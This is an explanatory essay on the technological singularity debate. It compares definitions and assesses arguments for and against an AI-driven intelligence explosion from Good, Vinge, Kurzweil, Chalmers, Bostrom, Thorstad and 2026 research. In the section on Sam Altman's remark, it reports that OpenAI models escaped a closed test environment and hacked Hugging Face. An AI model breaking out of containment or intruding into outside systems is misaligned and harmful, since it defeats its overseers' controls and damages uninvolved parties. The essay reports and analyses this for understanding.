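# The technological singularity debate, and whether more capable and autonomous AI enlarges externalities

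## What "technological singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes too fast for humans to predict or steer. In most versions, machines that design better machines cause the acceleration. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, such as the density at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied it to technology. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

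For decades, the technological singularity was discussed mostly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies began to say that it had arrived or was close, and critics replied that it had not. Much of this disagreement is about what the word means, and a person can accept any one of its meanings and reject the rest. Some writers mean an explosion of machine intelligence, and others mean a point beyond which nobody can forecast. Still others mean the steep part of a long exponential trend, or a date at which a quantity in an equation goes to infinity.

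### Four senses of the word

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same again. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. In this sense, a singularity happens because machines take over machine design from people. The argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve or what the upper limit would be, if any.

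Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, was more concerned with what people can foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that a greater-than-human intelligence would have a similar advantage over us. He saw four ways to get there: a superhuman computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

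Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technology that society would never properly absorb. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. A dog's mind running a million times faster, for example, would still think like a dog. He based his best guesses about the world after the singularity on strong superhumanity.

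People could cross a horizon of this sort without noticing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes, compared it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon (the boundary of no return) while everything still seems the same as before. If he is right, no measurement taken at the time could establish whether the singularity in Vinge's sense has begun.

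Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and computer scientist who popularized the term, bases the singularity on a trend of accelerating technological progress. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technology continues biological evolution, and that an evolutionary process speeds up exponentially because it uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next. In Kurzweil's account, as a technology such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Each method, or "paradigm", eventually exhausts its potential, but another replaces it and growth continues. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, by speed per thousand dollars. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966,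 and every year by the time he wrote.

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Kurzweil expects human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and the singularity, which he describes as the merging of human and machine intelligence, around 2045. Kurzweil sees the singularity more as a period than a point. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines it as a time when change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

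There are good reasons to doubt how much these curves can prove. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point. Every stretch of the same length looks alike once the vertical axis is rescaled, so a plot of yearly doublings appears to have its knee just before the year it ends, whether that is 1950 or 2045. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also object that improvement in a given technology tends to follow an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Kurzweil answers that a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off. This fits the history of computing, in which he counts integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm, but as a forecast it assumes that a successor will always arrive in time.

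Kurzweil's evidence for accelerating progress in general is weaker than his computer plot. It is a list of milestones, from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web, and someone has to choose what to include. Recent events are easier to remember and to divide finely, which alone can make the gaps between milestones appear to shrink. Kurzweil concluded from this list that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. A rate that starts at one year of progress per year and doubles every ten years adds up to about 14,800 years of progress over a century, and to more if the doubling itself speeds up, as he believes it does. The large total follows from the assumption of doubling, so it isn't additional evidence for it.

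In the strictest sense, which is mathematical, a finite-time singularity is a definite date at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. A quantity that doubles every year never reaches such a date. After a century it has grown about 10<sup>30</sup>-fold, but it is still finite. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the waiting times 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 2 years. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, and at the end of the second year the quantity has no finite value.

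Kurzweil's singularity is not a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite by a specific date. Even a "double exponential", in which the growth rate grows exponentially, has a finite value on every date, and *The Six Epochs* says that growth rates "will still be finite" but so extreme that they appear to rupture history. His three doubling times are not enough to tell which kind of growth is occurring, because doubling times shrink along both a double exponential and a curve that ends in a finite-time singularity.

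There can also be a horizon without an explosion. A single system that out-thinks people could make the future unpredictable without ever building a successor, and so could one of Vinge's biologically enhanced humans. An explosion may also stop at a ceiling. Suppose AI makes ten years of progress in one year and then meets a physical limit on computation. Machines have improved machines, as Good expected, but nothing has become infinite, and whether forecasters can still predict what follows depends on how high the limit was. Vinge thought human models could not describe what lies beyond the singularity, while Kurzweil holds that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extrapolates existing trends past the arrival of self-improving AI. Such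 extrapolation is hard to reconcile with either Good's sudden upswing or Vinge's unpredictability.

### Terms for the feedback loop

Recent research focuses less on "the singularity" than on the loop behind it, in which AI systems help make better AI systems. Writers also use the term for this loop, "recursive self-improvement", inconsistently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost every technology in human history. Favaro and Clark of the AI company Anthropic recently reserved it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Using a separate term for each idea would be clearer.

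| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems contribute to the making of better AI systems, which then contribute more, whether or not progress accelerates |
| Full automation of AI research | AI systems do all the research and engineering that improves AI, without human researchers |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or the computing power for training models |
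| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less |

The meaning in the last row comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in the same month, use a much stricter definition, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace for two years and then slowed, Chan and colleagues would call it an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not.

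Taken literally, the stricter event can happen only in a model. Chan and colleagues make this point about equations that produce infinite progress, noting that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that physical hardware can operate only so fast. Cunningham and colleagues base most of their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration, which real data could confirm or rule out.

Nothing described in the first three rows of the table guarantees an intelligence explosion under either definition. Recursive self-improvement can be weak. An AI system that saves each researcher an hour a week helps them build its successor, which may save them only an hour and five minutes.

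Cunningham and colleagues consider it a mistake to infer, as Good did, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even if research were fully automated, progress could slow if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Progress may also be limited by an input that automation does not supply, such as the computing power for experiments. They add that research may not be automated as soon as it can be, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in the work long after machines could do it as well for the same money.

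Self-sustaining acceleration comes closest. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for an explosion driven by software advances alone, but it is not sufficient, because the acceleration may be too gentle. If progress grew by 10% in one year, 12% in the next, 14% in the year after and so on, it would accelerate forever but remain finite on every date, and its growth rate would take 45 years to increase tenfold. The acceleration may also stop early, because the feedback loop can weaken as one input becomes a bottleneck that limits overall progress however much the others improve. Cunningham and colleagues add that capability could approach a hard limit while algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a given level of capability requires, kept accelerating.

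### Three test cases

Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which engineers use to design the next chips. Chan and colleagues mention this as a feedback loop that existed long before modern AI. It counts as recursive self-improvement only in the loosest sense, and it has not been self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. With a fixed number of engineers, the growth rate would have fallen.

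That history also bears on Kurzweil's plot, which shows the output, speed per dollar, but leaves out the growing number of people and the money behind it. His law does include rising resources as a separate loop, but growth that depends on investors paying for ever more engineers differs from machines speeding up progress unaided. The chip loop is also slow. New hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a laboratory can use an improved AI model for research almost at once, which is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. AI systems have started to help with chip design, so the conclusion about chips could change.

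A laboratory where AI writes most of the code, but models keep improving at their old pace, would have recursive self-improvement without an explosion, because nothing has accelerated. It would also lack full automation if people still chose the problems and judged the results. The coding part of this example is close to fact. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

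Its flat pace has two possible explanations, however. Writing code may never have held the work back, in which case the AI labour changed little. Or new ideas may have been getting harder to find, and the AI labour kept progress from slowing. Outsiders cannot tell which is right from the share of code alone. They need figures on the pace of progress and all its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish such figures, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories and the division of research spending between people and computing power. From the available data, they roughly estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

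The hardest case is a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Altman described a trend more than an event. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he said in the interview that AI was on an exponential curve and that no single moment stood out as the tipping point. This is roughly how Kurzweil uses the term. In a June 2025 essay, Altman had instead used Vinge's imagery and declared humanity "past the event horizon". But Shivam points out that in the same essay Altman claimed only a "larval version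 of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman had said a month earlier that AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied to Altman in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They argue that the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. Today's systems, they argue, do neither. A language model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from the break-in. Models do generate training data and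 write code for the software around them, but always within a loop that humans start.

Fixed weights do not rule out the process Good describes or the loop Chan and colleagues describe. Good's machine designs a successor and does not need to rewrite itself while running, and Chan and colleagues' loop also passes from one generation of models to the next. The human role in each round is a stronger objection to Altman, because it means that full automation had not happened. Vinge allowed for routes through networks and enhanced humans, so the definition that Riemer and Peter credit to him is narrower than his own.

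Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass", because human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs and wants, a model has neither, and no single scale measures both. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This unevenness is good evidence that nobody had built Good's ultraintelligent machine, which must beat people at every intellectual activity, but it is weak evidence that nobody could build one, because a machine can be better at each activity without there being a common scale of intelligence. The feedback loop requires even less, since AI systems need to be good at AI research but may remain very bad at much else.

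Altman's remark is therefore defensible in Kurzweil's sense, where it means that progress is exponential and already very fast. Nobody can check it in Vinge's sense, and it was wrong in Good's sense and in the mathematical one. Other executives have stretched the word in different ways. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing "in the foothills of the singularity". In October, Clark wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that the world was evidently in the singularity's early stages, while NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quoted him as expecting full recursive self-improvement to become possible in 2027. Clark's singularity can apparently begin before AI research runs without people. According to The Week, the scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives who make such claims had defined the term.

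### Two separate questions

The underlying question in the argument over the word "singularity" is whether AI will speed up its own development enough to produce an intelligence explosion. The answer depends on how fast ideas become harder to find, which inputs run short, and how much of the research machines can take over.

A different question is whether AI systems will produce larger externalities as they become more capable and need less human approval for individual steps. Externalities are the benefits and harms that fall on people who had no part in a decision. They depend on what the systems can do, how widely people deploy them, how much people let them do unsupervised, and who bears the harm when something goes wrong. All of these can change even if AI progress doesn't speed up. People could deploy AI more widely and supervise it less even if the models never improved again.

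In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a company with no part in OpenAI's test bore its consequences, and nothing in the episode required AI to have accelerated AI research. Riemer and Peter, who deny that a singularity has begun, regard the break-in as a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and think such failures are worth worrying about. Conversely, an intelligence explosion inside a sealed laboratory would affect few outsiders until someone used its products or the systems escaped. Acceleration matters to externalities mainly because, if years of advances arrived within months, as Chan and colleagues warn, society would have less time to steer away from the new risks or adapt to them.

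## The argument from machines that design better machines

The oldest argument for expecting an intelligence explosion is Good's, from 1965. Philosophers have since filled in steps he skipped, and their critics mostly dispute whether the growth he predicted could last.

### Good's inference

Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

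The supposition implies that the machine is better at design than people, but it doesn't imply an explosion, because the machine might still be unable to design anything better than itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap. He reasons that people designed the first machine, so it lies within the range of what people can design. A better designer can design machines beyond that range, and therefore one better than itself, and its successor can do the same. As the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good left this repetition implicit.

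Chalmers's repair has a weak point. Designing a modern AI system takes thousands of researchers and a great deal of computing power, so a machine that beats each researcher singly may still be a worse designer than all of them together. The usual answer is that anyone with enough computers can run many copies of the machine. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research with running costs like today's, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. This is a good answer, but it depends on the number and cost of the copies, neither of which appears in Good's premises.

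Good's argument also gives the order of events but not their timing. Chalmers takes the timing from a separate idea, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If processors double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and the designers are AI systems running on those processors, each doubling takes half as long as the one before because the designers work twice as fast. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. He accepts that physical law would stop both short of infinity.

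### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers defines three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises, each of which holds only if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to build others:

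1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

To support the equivalence premise, he argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people using foresight should be able to do it faster. He adds that the brain appears to be a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

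The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since parents cannot have cleverer children by reproducing better. A perfect simulation of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Current AI comes from machine learning, which is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The premise therefore looks safer now than it did in 2010, unless human-level intelligence is at or near a ceiling.

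Most of the difficulty lies in the amplification premise. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But machines could keep improving forever without an explosion. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

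Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. But he says the thesis has to hold only for one type of system over enough generations, perhaps a hundred, to reach superintelligence.

The argument can also be made without treating intelligence as a single quantity. Chalmers uses two capacities instead. The first, such as programming ability, must amplify itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. The second must be something people care about, such as the ability to do science, and must rise when the first rises far enough. This version avoids the objection that "general intelligence" means nothing for machines, but it can fail in a new way if the two capacities don't rise together. Programming ability might explode, for example, while the ability to wage war or make peace barely improves. Chalmers regards the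 strength of such correlations as an open question.

What Chalmers calls defeaters might also stop systems from using abilities they have. Defeaters include wars, shortages of energy or money, a lack of interest in building better systems, and deliberate prevention. He thought that if an explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be a lack of motivation or active prevention. When he put this to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not block the technology, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. Chan and colleagues now ask policymakers to consider limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, which would be defeaters in Chalmers's sense. Because his conclusion is conditional, a treaty that prevented an explosion would not refute it.

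Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed the computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University calls this the observational argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He objects that Turing's case is a single point from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that high returns last through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers.

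Chalmers could answer the second criticism by referring only to design ability instead of intelligence, as his two-capacity version allows. Thorstad replies that it isn't obvious that the systems Turing designed could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Both of Thorstad's criticisms are sound. They remove the evidence for the proportionality thesis but don't show that it is false. Such evidence would have to come from successive AI systems that do design work, and in 2010 there were hardly any to observe.

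### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), turned the question of whether returns diminish into a question about two quantities. Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. The speed of improvement is the first divided by the second:

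rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

If 100 units of effort a year go into improving a system with a recalcitrance of 20, the system gains five units of intelligence a year. It gains ten if the effort doubles or the recalcitrance halves. An explosion can therefore happen even while improvements get harder, so long as effort grows faster than recalcitrance.

Bostrom expected the effort to grow for a reason close to Good's. At first people supply nearly all of it, but later much of it comes from the AI system itself. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this chapter, says he calls this stage the "crossover". From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance is constant and effort is proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, which may be quite slow. To get faster growth, Bostrom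 assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one unit. On his figures, as Thorstad reports them, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

Bostrom based his claim of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same work, so the effort per unit (the recalcitrance) halves with each doubling. Thorstad objects that the effort was nowhere near constant. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) only by using vastly more labour and capital. He adds that doubling hardware capacity has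 never doubled intelligence.

His first correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, for a total of about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. If the chips had been the researchers, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, research effort would easily have grown faster than the difficulty of the research. The case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on the second correction, about how much research or intelligence a given amount of hardware produces.

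Thorstad also examines the five other reasons he finds in Bostrom's chapter for expecting low recalcitrance. He grants that developers could quickly improve the first simulated brain, train systems on more text or run them on better hardware, but sees no reason to think that such gains would last long enough. He thinks the other two reasons, a single clever software insight and a shift to general reasoning that a system applies to itself, restate the hope of an explosion without evidence. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that "overhangs", stocks of unused hardware or text that a new system could exploit at once, can be used only once, and that developers seemed to have used most of them already. Bostrom's ratio is therefore still a helpful way to set out the problem, but there is little support for the numbers he put into it.

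### Thorstad's objections to the growth

Apart from these replies, Thorstad makes a general case against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and doubts only that the growth could be so fast for so long. He aims to put the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, and does not claim that one is physically impossible.

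He first argues that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so the hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. As a caution, he cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Readers questioned this starting point in the comments on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on a forum for effective altruists. One cited David Roodman's 2020 analysis, according to which the growth of the world economy has been accelerating over the long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Another asked why the growth must be sustained. Someone answered that growth that soon levels off, as population growth did, is impressive but hardly a break in history. The questioner replied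 that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents in the world, whatever happens to growth afterwards.

Thorstad holds that a singularity requires machines far beyond people, which would take many rounds of improvement, while the questioner requires only enough rounds to pass the human level by a decisive margin. Even on Thorstad's test, Chalmers's version requires less speed than the version Thorstad mainly targets. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every two years, and he considers this often too slow for an explosion. Chalmers stipulated only that superintelligence would arrive within decades of AI+, so twenty years would be fast enough.

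#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad accepts that AI researchers might escape one cause of the decline in research productivity, the difficulty of mastering a large stock of knowledge. But he holds that the depletion of easy discoveries is a feature of the problem and would affect any researcher, human or artificial.

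If the proportionality thesis means that each gain in intelligence makes the next proportionate gain no harder, this objection probably defeats it. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require that assumption. The number of people fishing stays the same in the fishing example, whereas each improvement in Good's loop adds to the research workforce. A comment on *Summary* argues in economic terms that if the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty of improving them, progress speeds up even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. Economists model this with an equation that has one term for the growing workforce and another for the rising difficulty. Chan and colleagues judge from limited data that the workforce's growth would probably outweigh the rising difficulty once AI research is fully automated.

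After this reply, both sides still have something to prove. Thorstad has shown that ideas get harder to find, but not that the difficulty would grow faster than an automated workforce. Those who expect an explosion have to show that the workforce would grow faster, and a list of things that automated researchers would do well is not enough to show this.

#### Bottlenecks

The slowest part of an algorithm limits how fast the whole can run. If engineers make the steps that take up nine-tenths of a computation's running time instantaneous and leave the rest unchanged, the whole runs only ten times faster. Thorstad argues that AI research has similar bottlenecks. Some search methods may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough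 to halt an intelligence explosion.

His own example supports a weaker conclusion. A part that resists improvement caps the speed-up, but a tenfold cap still allows a year of progress in about five weeks, which meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. The cap also rises when people automate part of the remainder. If the share that isn't sped up falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the cap rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

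Bottlenecks therefore rule out Bostrom's curve to infinity and any argument that assumes unlimited speed. Whether they also rule out a large but finite acceleration depends on how much of the work is hard to speed up, which the argument does not establish.

#### Physical limits

Thorstad expects any path of AI improvement to eventually meet obstacles like those that have slowed Moore's law, and progress to slow while people look for ways around them. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, a size at which quantum effects start to interfere. Putting more energy through the same area also produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

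His opponents agree that limits exist. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. They disagree with him about how far away the limits are. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought the human brain close to the highest intelligence possible. Ord says that if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a model of explosive growth could be accurate only briefly and still describe an enormous increase in capability.

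Physical limits are a weak objection to superintelligence unless someone shows that they lie near the human level. They are a stronger objection to predictions of how soon it will arrive. Chalmers's argument about evolution concerns the best possible mind, but a shortage of chips or electricity could stop a particular laboratory well before it builds one. He was confident that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+, but he gave no figures.

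#### Performance grows more slowly than resources

In the fifty years to 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion. Thorstad observes that hardly anyone would say this made computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 study by Thompson and others of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow even faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

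The strength of this objection depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A player who is 400 points ahead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player who is 800 points ahead about a hundred times as much. Progress that is linear in Elo points is therefore exponential in the odds of winning. Chalmers had recognized that for any measure on which his own argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asked for a measure that matches people's intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions give little basis for choosing between Elo points and odds.

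Thorstad invited his opponents to supply other measures that consistently show exponential growth, and said in 2024 that no plausible one existed. There is now a candidate, the length of the AI research tasks that the best systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Chan and colleagues report that this has gone from seconds in 2023 to hours or days in 2026. Hours of expert work are not units of intelligence either, but they come closer to measuring the completed research that the feedback loop requires.

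The best reply therefore considers the amount of research labour instead of trying to measure intelligence. If AI systems need less computation to run, the same computers can support more of them, and research labour grows even if no individual system becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, because developers could also use the labour to make the systems more intelligent, but he points out that nobody has modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that machines will soon be thousands of times more intelligent than people, but weak against the claim that they will soon do thousands of times more research.

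### One machine, an economy or a society

Even a successful argument for an intelligence explosion would not establish whether it would happen in one AI system or across many. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system able to improve its own design might far surpass the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He cited human evolution as a sign that a few deep improvements can yield enormous gains, since fairly modest changes to the ape brain led to spacecraft. A machine that found such improvements could apply them to itself at once, without trading with others or waiting for them.

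Hanson agreed that growth could accelerate enormously, and thought the world economy might one day double in months or less, but he did not expect that growth to be concentrated in one place. Farming and industry had each sped up growth, but no single tribe or firm outgrew everybody else combined, because innovations consist of many small parts that different people discover, sell and copy. He expected machine intelligence to develop in the same way, through accumulated skills and knowledge spread over many firms.

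So far Hanson has been closer to the truth about how people build AI. Several companies, rather than one inventor with a clever program, compete at the frontier. According to Chan and colleagues, they are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But they are still only a small part of the economy, and acceleration could concentrate the gains further. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal forty months of progress at today's pace. For this reason, Ord warns that rapid self-improvement makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on whether copying speeds up as much as invention does.

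In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, rejected the idea of a lone self-improving mind. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so a bigger brain alone would do little. Most exceptionally gifted people accomplish nothing exceptional, he noted, because their circumstances limit them as much as their brains do. He also argued that no individual has designed a mind greater than the human mind, and that if one is ever built, it will be by a civilisation using tools and knowledge accumulated over centuries. He added that science already improves its own tools and recruits ever more researchers, yet appears to progress at a roughly steady pace.

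In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky argued that a mind's skills can extend well beyond the environment that shaped it, since human brains evolved for life on the savannah yet took people to the Moon. Chollet's argument still weakens Good's, because it denies that a lone machine's cleverness translates directly into better machines. But it applies more strongly to some kinds of work than to others. For AI research, most of the relevant environment is inside a data centre. Chan and colleagues observe that AI agents can change code, run it and quickly see whether the change helped, whereas advances in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. Chollet's view is therefore compatible with very fast progress in software and much slower progress elsewhere, which is the failure of correlation that Chalmers had worried about.

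James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, three researchers who work with Google, present a more recent version of the social view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They call the picture of one titanic mind almost certainly wrong and argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy. The researchers expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and compare its growth to that of a city.

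Their experimental evidence comes from inside single models. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that this reasoning often resembles a debate among several people with different views who question and correct one another. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way; the pattern became more common when developers rewarded accuracy alone. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved, which suggests that the debate contributes to accuracy.

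This is good evidence that several perspectives help a machine to reason. It is much weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion would be spread across society, because one company can own every participant in the debate. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. A million such copies in one data centre would work as a society, but could still give their owner the kind of lead Yudkowsky feared. Evans and colleagues also argue that focusing on a single machine leads to policies against a technology that may never exist, and that people should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. Such institutions would be useful in either case, but would not determine whether the gains stay with one owner.

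## The mathematics of growth that feeds on itself

Much of the argument between Good's defenders and his critics is about whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of research. Economists have a standard equation for this. When AI systems replace the human researchers in the equation, it gives exact conditions under which progress slows, stays steady or speeds up, and an estimate of how long a speed-up would take.

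### Three kinds of growth

Let A be a measure of how good AI systems are, and dA/dt the speed at which A rises. The simplest model of growth that feeds on itself is

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

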